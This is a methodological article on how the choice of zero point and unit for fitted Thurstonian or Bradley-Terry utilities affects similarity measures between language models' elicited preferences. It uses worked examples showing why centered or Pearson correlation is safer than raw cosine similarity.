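# Normalizing fitted utilities before comparing language models' preferences

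## What a fitted utility vector contains, and what the choices leave open

Researchers can study a language model's preferences by describing two states of the world, asking which one it would rather have, and repeating this for thousands of pairs. They then fit a number to each state, which economists call a utility, so that states the model tends to pick get higher numbers than states it tends to pass over. They can do the same with a second model and compare the two sets of utilities. Some researchers have concluded from such comparisons that language models grow more alike in their values as they grow more capable.

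A model's choices only partly determine its fitted utilities. The zero point of a utility vector is arbitrary, and its unit is either arbitrary too or a by-product of how noisily the model answers. Anyone computing a similarity between two vectors therefore has to set a zero and a unit first, deliberately or by default. This step is called normalization, and different normalizations can lead to different conclusions about the same two models. Which normalizations are legitimate depends on what the models' choices determine.

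An outcome is one of the described states of the world that a model has to choose between. A utility vector is the list of one model's fitted utilities, with one number per outcome, in a fixed order.

### From answers to choice probabilities

In *Utility Engineering* (NeurIPS 2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues drew up 500 outcomes and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. The outcomes range from trivial to catastrophic, and include receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a ten percent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid that devastates the Earth. Each question presents two outcomes, labelled A and B, as observations about the state of the world and asks which implied state the model would prefer. The model has to reply with a single letter, so it cannot express indifference.

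A model may answer the same question differently the next time, so Mazeika and colleagues collected 20 answers per pair of outcomes, ten in each order. They took the share of answers favouring an outcome as the probability that the model chooses it. This gives coarse probabilities, in steps of five percentage points, but they found that collecting more answers per pair hardly changed the resulting utilities.

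Presenting each pair of outcomes in both orders is essential. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A every time, whichever of the two was labeled A. When the money was raised to $10,000 or cut to $1,000, it went back to choosing by content. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the fixed letter as the model's way of expressing indifference in a format that does not allow for it, and averaging over the two orders turns it into a probability of 50 percent. As evidence, they report that utilities fitted to the averaged data predict held-out choices much better across a wide range of models. A bias toward one letter that takes over when the content has little influence would produce much the same pattern. Under either interpretation, averaging is needed to keep an outcome's position in the prompt from affecting its utility.

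Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, far too many to ask about 20 times each. Mazeika and colleagues compared 8,965 pairs per model, about 7 percent of the total, which still required some 179,000 answers. Their procedure starts with randomly chosen pairs, with every outcome appearing in two, and fits provisional utilities. It then adds pairs in batches, favouring those whose provisional utilities are close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons so far, and refits after each batch. This is a sensible way to use a limited number of questions, since it doesn't take 20 answers to learn which of two very unequal outcomes a model prefers. But the distance between outcomes far apart on the scale is then estimated mostly from chains of comparisons between outcomes with similar utilities. The fit adds up the utility differences along these chains, and the size of each difference depends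 on the choice model.

### Two choice models

A choice model translates gaps in utility into choice probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed the idea in 1927. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with a normal distribution. At every question the model in effect draws one value for each of the two outcomes, and the higher draw wins. The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is then

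P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where μ(x) is the mean of the utility of x, σ²(x) is its variance (so that σ(x), the standard deviation, measures how much the draws for x scatter), and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which turns a number into a probability: Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. The preprint, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), spells out where the formula comes from. If the two draws are independent, their difference also has a normal distribution, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). The model chooses x when the difference is positive, and the formula is the probability of that. With means of 1 and 0 and both standard deviations equal to 1, for instance, the model should choose x in Φ(1/√2), or 76 percent, of cases.

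Fitting the model adjusts each outcome's mean and variance until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed ones. With 500 outcomes, there are 1,000 parameters. The utility vector consists of the 500 means, and comparisons between models usually don't use the variances.

The main alternative is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each outcome a single score s and sets

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(x) − s(y)))

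where e is the base of the natural logarithm. An equivalent and perhaps more intuitive statement is that the log odds of choosing x over y equal s(x) − s(y). A gap of 0 gives even odds, and a gap of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, or 73 percent. In the LessWrong post *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, for example, the researchers used a Bradley-Terry model to rank the values that language models favour, with an extra term for questions whose wording leans toward one side.

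*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects arguments that lead to this formula. One starts from Thurstone's two noisy draws but replaces the normal distribution, which typically describes the average of many random contributions, with the Gumbel distribution, which typically describes the largest. The two models therefore differ in the assumed shape of the noise. Hamilton and colleagues note that the fits are usually very similar in practice. Suppose a language model chooses x over y 80 percent of the time and y over z 80 percent of the time. Bradley-Terry multiplies the odds, 4 to 1 times 4 to 1, and predicts that it will choose x over z 94.1 percent of the time. A Thurstonian model with equal variances predicts 95.4 percent, a difference too small to detect with 20 answers.

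In both models, if an outcome wins or loses every comparison, the fit keeps improving as its utility moves further from the rest. Cattelan (2012), in the review *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, notes that the estimate is then infinite unless the analyst adds a penalty or similar correction. Bradley-Terry estimates are finite if and only if, however one divides the outcomes into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. A set of 500 outcomes that includes the devastation of the Earth may well violate this condition. If it does, the choices show only that the worst outcome lies far below the rest, and its number in the utility vector reflects the penalty or the point at which the optimizer stopped.

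### What stays undetermined

A quantity is identified if the choice probabilities determine it, and unidentified if it can change without changing any of them. For both choice models, the formula shows which part is unidentified.

The choices do not determine the zero point of the utilities. Both formulas use only differences between utilities, so adding a constant c to every utility leaves μ(x) − μ(y) unchanged, and we could not determine c by asking more questions of the same type. Statisticians therefore impose a constraint. The two most common, according to Cattelan, are making the utilities sum to zero and setting the utility of one reference object to zero.

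Cattelan's running example shows how different the same utilities can look depending on that choice. In pairwise comparisons, 303 students in Vienna said at which of six universities they would prefer to spend a period abroad. With Stockholm as the reference object, a Thurstone model gives London 0.98, Paris 0.56, Barcelona 0.33, St. Gallen 0.33, Milan 0.24 and Stockholm 0. If the mean, 0.41, is subtracted so that the utilities sum to zero, London has 0.58 and Paris 0.15, while the other four have negative values. In both versions, the gap between London and Paris is 0.42, and the model predicts that 66 percent of choices between the two go to London. A reader who took the sign of a utility to show liking or disliking would draw opposite conclusions about Milan from the two versions. Cattelan notes that two people can give identical answers in every comparison even though one likes everything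 on offer and the other dislikes all of it. The same must hold for two language models. Any similarity measure that multiplies raw utilities together, as cosine similarity does, therefore also depends on where the zero is set.

Another obstacle to comparing models is that the prompts leave the rest of the world unspecified, so each model makes its own assumptions about the starting point. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of a model that already believes cancer has been cured and therefore places relatively little value on observing that it has been. They found little distortion of this kind in practice. Where it does occur, changing the zero can't correct it, because that moves all entries of the vector together and leaves the distorted entry's position relative to the others unchanged.

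Now the unit. In the Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each outcome, multiply every μ and every σ by the same positive number k. The expression inside Φ becomes

k(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(k²σ²(x) + k²σ²(y))

and since the square root equals k times the old square root, k cancels. Every probability stays as it was. So of the 1,000 parameters in the fit of Mazeika and colleagues, the choices can determine at most 998, and the zero and the unit have to come from somewhere else: a constraint, or the values from which the optimizer started. If one model's vector gives an outcome 0.9 and another's gives it 1.8, that tells us nothing until the two vectors share a unit. Looking at the variances would help, because the size of the means relative to the variances is identified. A utility vector that contains only the means has lost that information.

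Even this count assumes that the draws for different outcomes are independent. In a three-object example from Cattelan's review, uncorrelated draws with variances of 1, 1 and 1 lead to the same choices as suitably correlated draws with variances of 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25. This is because choices depend only on the differences between draws, and the difference between any two draws has variance 2 in both versions. The fitted variance of a single outcome therefore supports few conclusions.

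The Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, has no σ that could grow along with the scores, so multiplying the scores changes the predicted choice probabilities. Doubling every score turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2, which raises the choice probability from 73 to 88 percent. Data can distinguish these probabilities, so the scale is identified. The same is true of a Thurstonian model in which the analyst has fixed every σ at 1. Both models measure score gaps relative to the noise. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, drew marketing researchers' attention to this property of logit models, the family that includes Bradley-Terry. They said that the unit of the utility scale is inversely related to the variance of the errors, and that this was not generally recognized even though such models were widely used. So if two language models value everything identically but one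 answers with half as much noise, all its Bradley-Terry scores will be twice as large.

The unit is free in one model and fixed in the other because the models make different assumptions about noise. Song, Qu and colleagues (2026) give a short argument that explains this in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*. In their model, item i beats item j whenever its advantage in merit exceeds a random noise term. Multiplying the merits and the noise by the same positive number leaves every choice, and therefore every probability, unchanged. If nothing is known about the size of the noise, the unit of the merits is free. Bradley-Terry assumes a fixed size for the noise, which fixes the unit. In every case, the choices determine the ratio of utility gaps to noise, and the models differ only in how they express that ratio.

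Even when the noise sets the unit, the unit depends partly on convention. If a model chooses x over y 73 percent of the time, the gap between them is 1 in Bradley-Terry scores. The gap is 0.87 in a Thurstonian model that fixes each σ at 1, and 0.62 in one that fixes the variance of the difference at 1, as in the university example. Anyone comparing raw numbers from two papers first has to check which convention each paper uses.

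Utilities fitted with the Thurstonian model are identified up to shift and scale when σ is free. People often describe Bradley-Terry scores, and Thurstonian utilities with σ fixed at 1, the same way, but only their shift is free, and rescaling them changes the choices they predict. A researcher can still have good reasons to rescale Bradley-Terry scores before comparing models, but should do so deliberately, because rescaling discards information about how decisively each model chose.

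### Three meanings of "unique"

Some of the confusion about normalization arises because decision theorists, economists and statisticians use the word "utility" for numbers that are unique in different senses.

The weakest kind of utility is ordinal. Suppose a model's preferences are complete, so that it has a preference or is indifferent between any two outcomes, and transitive, so that preferring x to y and y to z implies preferring x to z. Then we can assign each outcome a number so that the preferred outcome always has the higher one. Any strictly increasing transformation of these numbers represents the same preferences. For example, utilities of 0, 1 and 2 are equivalent to 0, 1 and 100, so it makes no sense to ask whether the middle outcome is close to the bottom one. Mazeika and colleagues introduce utility functions in this sense, as "unique up to monotonic transformations". If utilities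 were only ordinal, no similarity measure that uses their sizes would have a definite value.

Expected utility is stronger. It concerns lotteries, meaning gambles that yield different outcomes with stated probabilities, and it requires that the utility of a lottery equal the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This gives the spacing a meaning. Suppose a model prefers x to y and y to z, and is indifferent between having y for certain and a lottery with probability p of x and probability 1 − p of z. Then U(y) = pU(x) + (1 − p)U(z), which rearranges to

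(U(y) − U(z)) / (U(x) − U(z)) = p

So p gives the position of y between z and x on the utility scale. If p is 0.9, y lies nine tenths of the way from z to x, and squaring the utilities or making any other nonlinear change would put it in the wrong place. Adding a constant to every utility or multiplying them all by a positive number preserves this position, and no other changes are allowed. Economists call this cardinal utility.

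The utilities in a utility vector belong to neither type, at least not by construction. Their spacing comes from noise in the model's choices. The fit places two outcomes close together when the model often switches between them and far apart when it almost always chooses the same one, and the exact distance depends on the assumed noise distribution. If the model chooses 73 to 27 on one pair and 99 to 1 on another, the second gap is 4.6 times the first under Bradley-Terry and 3.8 times under normal noise of constant size. If the size of the noise can vary from outcome to outcome, these two pairs alone allow almost any ratio, and only the remaining comparisons constrain it.

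In *Time Will Tell*, an economics paper on human choices, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) call it a well-known but rarely stated fact that choices reveal nothing about preferences without assumptions about the noise. They add that with suitable assumptions one can "learn" anything. Without such assumptions, we can't infer even which of two options has the higher average utility from which is chosen more often. Suppose the difference between the draws for x and y is +1 in 60 percent of cases and −2 in the other 40 percent. Then x is chosen more often, although its average utility is 0.2 lower than that of y. Symmetric noise in the difference between the draws rules this out, and both choice models above assume it. Inferring the spacing of utilities as well as their order requires a further assumption about how the noise in one pair relates to the noise in another. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues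 use the term Fechnerian for models such as logit and probit, in which the difference in utility follows the same form of distribution in every pair. For human subjects, they propose replacing some of these assumptions with data on response times, since people take longer over close decisions.

For the order of outcomes, their warning seems to be meant for a worse situation than this one, because symmetry is a mild assumption and the order predicts new choices well. Mazeika and colleagues tested fitted utilities on pairs they had kept out of the fit and found an accuracy of 92.0 percent for GPT-4o, against 50.3 percent for a simulated respondent that answers at random. That accuracy counts how often the outcome with the higher fitted utility is also the one the model chose more often. Any increasing transformation of the utilities leaves the count unchanged, so the accuracy is good evidence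 for the order of the outcomes but no evidence for the spacing between them.

Their experiments with lotteries come closer to testing the spacing. They fitted utilities to both lotteries and plain outcomes, then checked whether each lottery's utility matched the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. If it does, the spacing inferred from noise agrees with the spacing that expected utility theory would assign. The mismatch was smaller in models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with a correlation of −87 percent. This suggests that for capable models the spacing is more than an artefact of the normal distribution. However, the mismatch is measured as an average absolute error in units of utility, so comparing it across models assumes that they already share a unit.

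*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when no set of scores fits the choices exactly, a Bradley-Terry fit returns the closest approximation, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. The same argument applies to a Thurstonian fit by maximum likelihood. With the adaptive procedure described above, most of the data comes from pairs of near neighbours, so the fit will match close pairs better at the expense of distant ones. Two researchers who asked the same model about the same outcomes but selected different pairs could therefore get somewhat different utility vectors, even with unlimited answers per pair.

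### Which changes a similarity measure ignores

A similarity measure is safe to use when its value stays the same under every change to the utilities that the choices leave open. Four measures are common. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of the two vectors after subtracting each vector's mean from its entries. A rank correlation, such as Spearman's or Kendall's, depends only on the order of the outcomes. Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the vectors' entries.

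Each model's zero and unit come from a separate fit, so the relevant changes are those applied to one vector while the other stays fixed. For a Thurstonian model with free σ, the comparison measure must stay the same when one vector is shifted or multiplied by a positive constant, as Pearson and rank correlations do. For Bradley-Terry scores, only the shift is arbitrary, so the measure doesn't need Pearson correlation's invariance to scale. A reader who distrusts the assumed form of the noise, but accepts that it is symmetric, can use only rank correlation.

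| Measure | Adding a constant to one vector | Multiplying one vector by a positive number | Any strictly increasing transformation of one vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | changes | unchanged | changes |
| Pearson correlation | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| Rank correlation | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Euclidean distance | changes | changes | changes |

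## Setting the zero point: centering, and why cosine and Pearson can differ

Adding a constant to every entry of a utility vector changes its cosine similarity to other vectors, so anyone who computes a cosine needs to know where the fitting procedure put the zero. Often the software sets the zero rather than the researcher, and different procedures put it in different places.

### Where the zero comes from

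A common convention is to center the utilities by subtracting their mean over the outcomes from each one, so that they sum to zero. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven language models and centered each set. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, did the equivalent for Bradley-Terry scores, using a prior (an assumption about which scores are plausible before seeing any data) under which the scores sum to zero.

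Many fits are centered even when the analyst doesn't center them explicitly. The penalty that analysts add to keep scores finite is often proportional to the sum of the squared scores. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change how well the scores fit the choices, but it does change the penalty, which is smallest when the mean is zero, so the fitted scores have a mean of zero. If the penalty pulls the scores toward some other value, their mean is that value instead.

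Without a penalty, the zero point depends on where the optimizer started. In a Bradley-Terry fit by plain gradient ascent, each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount, so the mean of the scores never moves. If all scores start at zero, the fitted scores are centered. If 500 scores start at draws from a standard normal distribution, their mean will typically be about 0.04 away from zero, which is harmless. Optimizers that adapt the step size separately for each parameter, such as Adam, can change the two scores by different amounts, so the mean can drift.

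Other procedures fix one outcome's score at zero. An analyst can fit a Bradley-Terry model as an ordinary logistic regression, with one column per outcome that holds 1 if the outcome appears as option A, −1 if it appears as option B, and 0 otherwise. Each row sums to zero, so the regression has no unique solution until the analyst drops a column. The dropped outcome becomes the reference, and every other score is a difference from it. If the software drops the first outcome, the zero point depends on the order in which the outcomes are listed.

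Another option is to set each vector's zero at its lowest value. The Alignment Forum post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* includes two normalizations of this kind, max-min and mean-min. They suit comparisons where every utility function should span a common range, but they make the zero depend on the single worst outcome.

Finally, some software returns strengths instead of scores. An outcome's strength is e raised to the power of its Bradley-Terry score, so it is always positive, and the probability of choosing x over y is the strength of x divided by the sum of the two strengths. The Python package choix has functions that convert strengths into scores with mean zero and scores into strengths with mean one. The choice of zero doesn't affect its tools for comparing two fits, because the root-mean-square error function centers both vectors first and the other two functions compare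 only rankings. If a user exports the numbers and computes a cosine elsewhere, the choice of zero can still affect the result.

### What the zero does to a cosine

Take two utility vectors u and v over the same n outcomes. Let m₁ and m₂ be their means, s₁ and s₂ their standard deviations over the outcomes (dividing by n), and r their Pearson correlation. Write each entry as the mean plus a deviation, so that uᵢ = m₁ + aᵢ and vᵢ = m₂ + bᵢ. The dot product is then

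Σ uᵢvᵢ = n·m₁m₂ + m₁Σbᵢ + m₂Σaᵢ + Σaᵢbᵢ

Deviations from a mean sum to zero, so the two middle terms vanish. The last term equals n·s₁s₂r, by the definition of the Pearson correlation. By the same steps, the squared length of u is n(s₁² + m₁²) and that of v is n(s₂² + m₂²). Dividing the dot product by the product of the lengths cancels n and gives

cosine = (s₁s₂r + m₁m₂) / √((s₁² + m₁²)(s₂² + m₂²))

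The models' choices don't depend on the means m₁ and m₂, but these means can dominate the cosine. Suppose two models have unrelated preferences, so that r = 0, and both vectors have a standard deviation of 1. If both means are 2, the cosine is 4/5, or 0.8. If one mean is 2 and the other is −2, the cosine is −0.8. The same two models can therefore appear to have very similar or nearly opposite preferences. With large enough means, an analyst could produce any cosine between −1 and 1.

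When both vectors are centered, their means are zero and the formula reduces to r, so a "centered cosine" is a Pearson correlation. If only one is centered, the product m₁m₂ is still zero and the cosine has the same sign as r, but the other vector's mean adds to its length and moves the cosine toward zero. For example, if r = 0.8 and the remaining mean is as large as the standard deviation, the cosine is 0.57.

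Variance scaling divides a centered vector by its standard deviation. It changes neither cosine similarity nor Pearson correlation, because a positive factor cancels out of both. Z-scoring centers the vector and then scales it, so any change it makes to a cosine comes from the centering. Dividing an uncentered vector by its standard deviation rescales the mean along with everything else, which leaves the cosine as misleading as before.

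What matters is therefore the size of each mean relative to the spread. If we write t for m/s and suppose that both vectors have the same t, the formula becomes

cosine = (r + t²) / (1 + t²)

which is a weighted average of r and 1. With t = 0.1, the distortion is at most 0.02, so a slightly off-center fit is nothing to worry about. With t = 1, a correlation of 0 turns into a cosine of 0.50, and a correlation of 0.80 turns into 0.90. A shared offset raises low correlations more than high ones, so it makes differences between pairs of models look smaller than they are.

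The problem is worse if t varies from model to model. Suppose every pair of models in a study has a correlation of 0.3, but t rises from 0 among the weakest models to 1 among the strongest. The cosine will rise from 0.30 to 0.65, and the models will appear to converge on a plot even though their correlation has not changed. This could happen if the reference outcome were a catastrophe that stronger models reject more consistently, since the rest of their utilities would then lie further above zero relative to their spread.

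### Five outcomes, several zeros

For example, two models might have Bradley-Terry scores A = (2, 1, 0, −1, −2) and B = (1, 2, 0, −2, −1) over the same five outcomes. They agree on which two outcomes are best and which two are worst, but order each pair differently. Both vectors already sum to zero. Their dot product is 8 and each has a squared length of 10, so the centered cosine is 8/10 = 0.80.

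| Convention | A | B | Cosine | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores sum to zero | (2, 1, 0, −1, −2) | (1, 2, 0, −2, −1) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| First outcome at zero | (0, −1, −2, −3, −4) | (0, 1, −1, −3, −2) | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Each model's lowest outcome at zero | (4, 3, 2, 1, 0) | (3, 4, 2, 0, 1) | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Exponentiated strengths | (7.39, 2.72, 1, 0.37, 0.14) | (2.72, 7.39, 1, 0.14, 0.37) | 0.65 | 0.40 |

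All four rows describe the same preferences and predict the same choice probabilities. Yet the cosine ranges from 0.65 to 0.93, enough to change how a reader would describe the two models.

The cosine also depends on which outcome is set to zero. It is 0.80 with the third outcome at zero, because that outcome happens to lie at the mean of both vectors, and 0.85 with any of the other four. When each model's lowest outcome is set to zero, the two zeros refer to different outcomes, the fifth for A and the fourth for B. Both vectors then have a mean of 2, and this common offset accounts for the whole rise in cosine from 0.80 to 0.93.

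The cosine between strengths doesn't depend on the zero of the scores, because adding a constant to every score multiplies every strength by the same factor. But exponentiation stretches the top of the scale and squeezes the bottom. In A, the best outcome supplies 86 percent of the squared length, so the cosine mostly measures whether the two models have the same top outcome. The cosine also can't be negative, because strengths are always positive. For A and its exact reverse, the cosine is −1 between scores but 0.08 between strengths. Centering the strengths doesn't solve this, as the Pearson correlation of 0.40 in the table shows, but taking logarithms before centering does.

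Anchoring at the lowest outcome can distort the cosine far more in real data than in this example, because a typical list of outcomes includes a few disasters with utilities far below the rest. Suppose the lowest utility is 6 standard deviations below the mean for one model and 8 for another. Shifting both minima to zero gives a cosine of 0.98 if the models' utilities have a correlation of 0, and 0.997 if they have a correlation of 0.9, so the cosine hardly differs between no agreement and strong agreement. The lowest utility is also often the least reliable one in the vector, because the choices barely constrain the utility of an outcome that always loses.

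The mean is also preferable to any single reference outcome because it is less noisy. An error in the reference outcome's utility shifts all the other entries by the same amount, which changes an uncentered cosine but not a Pearson correlation. If the errors are independent and of similar size, the mean of 500 utilities has an error about 22 times smaller than a single utility does.

### Re-centering when the list changes

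The zero of a centered utility is the expected utility of an outcome drawn at random from the list, so the model prefers any outcome with a positive value to a random draw. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* uses a similar idea in its max-mean normalization, which fixes the mean and the highest value. The distance between the two is how much an agent that knew nothing about its own utility function would gain by learning it, since without that knowledge it could do no better than choose at random.

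This interpretation ties the zero to the list, as Zhou and Ackerman's results show. They fitted utilities separately for four domains: people of different religions saved, animals of different species saved, people of different countries saved, and political policies. For Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, saving one human has a utility of +2.17 in the list of animals, where the alternatives include saving cockroaches and jellyfish. Saving one Christian has a utility of −2.15 in the list of religions, where many of the alternatives save hundreds of people. Both options save one human. The two fits may also have different units, but changing the unit can't change a utility's sign.

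Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model writes better when it is told that success will bring about an outcome it prefers. In one check, they related writing quality to the utility gap between two offered outcomes from the same domain. In another, they related it to an outcome's utility level. They found no reliable trend in either, but the result for gaps is easier to interpret because a gap within one domain does not depend on where the zero is set. If a single trend line combines levels from different domains, those levels are measured from different zeros, and a utility of −2 in one domain may describe much the same event as +2 in another.

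The mean depends on which outcomes are included, so analysts have to center again whenever they compare vectors over a different set. Suppose they drop the two worst outcomes from the five-outcome example, leaving A = (2, 1, 0) and B = (1, 2, 0). With the old zero, the cosine is still 0.80. Subtracting the new means, which are both 1, gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), and the cosine falls to 0.50. The higher figure partly reflects the models' agreement that these three outcomes are, on average, better than the two that were dropped.

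The same care is needed when the lists only partly overlap. One model may have refused to answer about some outcomes, or two research groups may have used different lists with 300 outcomes in common. Each vector is then centered over its own full list, so its mean over the shared outcomes may not be zero. If both lists also contained many disasters outside the shared set, the shared outcomes will have positive means in both vectors, and the cosine will be too high. If one list contained extra disasters and the other extra windfalls, the means will have opposite signs, and the cosine will be too low. Re-centering both vectors on the shared outcomes solves this, and software that computes a Pearson correlation on the shared entries does so automatically.

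Re-centering a subset, such as environmental policies, removes the difference between its average utility and that of all other policies. This difference is identified within a single fit, even though the overall zero is arbitrary, and two models may disagree about it. An analyst who cares about such differences can report each category's average, relative to the mean of the full list, alongside the correlation within that category.

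In all these cases, centering means subtracting the same number from every entry of a model's vector. This differs from subtracting the consensus vector (the average of the compared models' z-scored vectors), which removes a separate amount for each outcome.

### When zero has a meaning

The best argument against centering is that some zeros aren't arbitrary. People distinguish between good and bad events as well as between better and worse ones, and a natural dividing line is the point where they are indifferent between an event and nothing happening. If a model has such a point, centering discards information about which outcomes lie below it.

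Suppose we also know how each model in the example of A and B ranks "nothing happens". The first model gives it a utility of −1.5, so four of the five outcomes are better than nothing. The second gives it 1.5, so only the second outcome is. With these utilities as the zero points, the vectors are (3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5, −1.5, −3.5, −2.5), and their cosine is −0.15, while the centered cosine is still 0.80. The two models would behave much alike if they had to pick between outcomes from the list, but if they could also decline to act, they would disagree about whether to act on three of the five. That difference matters to someone deciding how much freedom to give them.

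The objection is sound, but it doesn't justify keeping the zeros that fitting software produces by default. None of the conventions described above sets zero at the utility of nothing happening, unless the analyst has chosen that outcome as the reference. Without that choice, the zero doesn't separate good outcomes from bad ones, so centering the vector loses no information about which are which.

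The sign of an ordinary utility can mislead, as two sets of results show. In Zhou and Ackerman's data, the average rank correlation between utility and the number of lives saved within the same religion, species or country is 0.9998. If saving two people is better than saving one, saving one is presumably better than saving nobody. Yet many single rescues have strongly negative utilities because the list also includes larger rescues. Chawla and colleagues asked models which of two people a runaway car should hit, and counted the chosen victim as the winner. A positive score means that the model is more willing to sacrifice that person than the average person in the set, but it might well prefer to sacrifice nobody if given that option.

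Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, discusses a more direct attempt to find a zero. Ren and colleagues (2026) showed language models pairs of conversations, formatted as though the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". That wording fits two pleasant experiences as well as two unpleasant ones, so we can't tell from the answers alone whether an experience was pleasant or unpleasant. Ren and colleagues then located an absolute zero on the fitted scale and treated utilities above it as positive and those below it as negative. They also had the models rate single experiences from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning neither happy nor unhappy.

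A neutral midpoint like this gives each experience its own sign, and an analyst could set zero at the utility where the average rating crosses 4. That crossing would be imprecise, because the ratings and the fitted utilities had an average correlation of only 0.47 across 42 models, so the two methods would often disagree about experiences near the middle. It is also unclear what this zero would measure. Williams argues that these experiments don't separate pleasant or unpleasant states from related things such as preferences, value judgments and role-play. Comparing preferences requires a zero at which the model is indifferent between having an outcome and not having it, and a model could rate a conversation as sad and still prefer having had it.

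### How to elicit a real zero

The most direct method is to add "nothing happens" to the list of outcomes, compare it with the others, and use its utility as the zero. This works only if every model interprets the phrase in the same way and relative to the same starting state of the world, so the prompt should describe that starting state, and the researcher should check that several wordings of the null outcome have similar utilities.

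The null outcome also needs far more comparisons than the others, because any error in its position shifts the whole vector. If the other outcomes' scores are known, 20 comparisons with outcomes about as appealing as the null outcome give its Bradley-Terry score a standard error of about 0.45. Reducing that to 0.1 takes 400 comparisons. If the null outcome beats everything or loses to everything, no number of comparisons can determine its score, and the list needs more good outcomes or more bad ones, respectively.

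Researchers can also ask a model whether a single outcome should happen. Outcomes for which the model answers yes half the time mark the zero. But a general tendency to say yes would shift that point for every outcome, just as a preference for the letter A distorts a forced choice. Phrasing half the questions as whether to prevent the outcome would balance this out.

A third method uses bundles. If the utility of two outcomes together is the sum of their separate utilities, measured from a true zero, then the fitted numbers reveal how far they are off. Suppose every fitted utility û equals the true one plus an unknown constant c. The bundle contains c once, but the sum of its parts contains it twice, so

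c = û(x) + û(y) − û(x and y)

If x has a fitted utility of 1.5, y has 0.8 and the bundle has 1.3, then c is 1.0. The true utility of y is −0.2, so adding y to x makes things worse even though y's fitted utility is positive. The method assumes that the outcomes don't interact, which is roughly true for a kayak and a new species of frog but false for two kayaks. Computing c from many different bundles tests this assumption, because the values should agree if it holds.

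Lotteries can't do this job. They help with the spacing of utilities, but a model's choices between gambles are compatible with any zero.

Even with a real zero, an uncentered cosine is a poor summary because it combines agreement about the order and spacing of outcomes with agreement about how good they are overall. A clearer summary gives the Pearson correlation and the number of outcomes that are above the null outcome for one model and below it for the other. For the two models above, the correlation is 0.80, and three of the five outcomes differ in this way.

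## Setting the unit: variance scaling and what it discards

Centering puts zero at each model's mean utility, but the units can still differ between models. The usual remedy is variance scaling, which gives every model's utilities a standard deviation of 1. Scaling doesn't change cosine similarity or Pearson correlation, but it does change the results of subtracting one model's utilities from another's or averaging utilities across models.

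### What scaling changes

Suppose three models have Bradley-Terry scores K = (1, 0, −1), L = (3, 0, −3) and M = (−1, 0, 1) over the same three outcomes. K and L rank the outcomes in the same order, although L chooses more decisively, and M ranks them in the opposite order. On raw scores, the Euclidean distance from K to L is √8, or about 2.83, which is the same as the distance from K to M. After z-scoring, K and L have identical scores, and M is about 3.46 away from both.

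For any two centered vectors with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and Pearson correlation r, the squared distance is

n(s₁² + s₂² − 2s₁s₂r) = n[(s₁ − s₂)² + 2s₁s₂(1 − r)]

The first term in the square brackets measures only the difference in spread. Clustering algorithms that use Euclidean distances therefore tend to group models by decisiveness unless the analyst scales the vectors first.

Averages have a similar problem. The mean of L and M is (1, 0, −1), which keeps L's ordering only because L's scores are larger in magnitude. After z-scoring, the two cancel out. The consensus vector is therefore the mean of the z-scored vectors.

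Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, so it also depends on the unit. Mazeika and colleagues used it to map language models and simulated US politicians by their utilities for 150 policy proposals. The first component separated left from right and accounted for 74.0 percent of the variance. On such a map, a model can be near the middle because its preferences are moderate or because its utilities are small.

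Mazeika and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce the choice probabilities of a simulated citizen assembly, and they interpret its new position on the map as a reduction in political bias. But if the assembly's members often disagreed, its probabilities would be close to 50 percent. Training on them could shrink the model's utilities and move it toward the middle even if it still ranked the policies in the same order. The model's preferences probably did change somewhat, since its agreement with the assembly's majority choices rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. Z-scoring the utility vectors before the analysis would show how much of the move remains.

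The spread between models on each outcome is the measure of convergence most likely to mislead. If every model's utility vector has the same standard deviation s, the average variance between models is proportional to s²(1 − r̄), where r̄ is the mean correlation between pairs of models. For example, r̄ might be 0.3 among weak models and 0.8 among strong ones, with the strong models having twice the standard deviation. If s is 1 for the weak models, s²(1 − r̄) rises from 0.7 to 0.8, so the strong models appear slightly further apart although they agree much more.

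### Three measures, one result

Scaling fixes these distortions, but it also makes several of the measures redundant. A z-scored vector has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so its squared entries sum to n. The products of two such vectors' entries sum to nr. The squared distance between them is therefore

Σ(uᵢ − vᵢ)² = n + n − 2nr = 2n(1 − r)

With 500 outcomes, a correlation of 0.8 always means a distance of 14.1, and a correlation of 0.9 always means a distance of 10.

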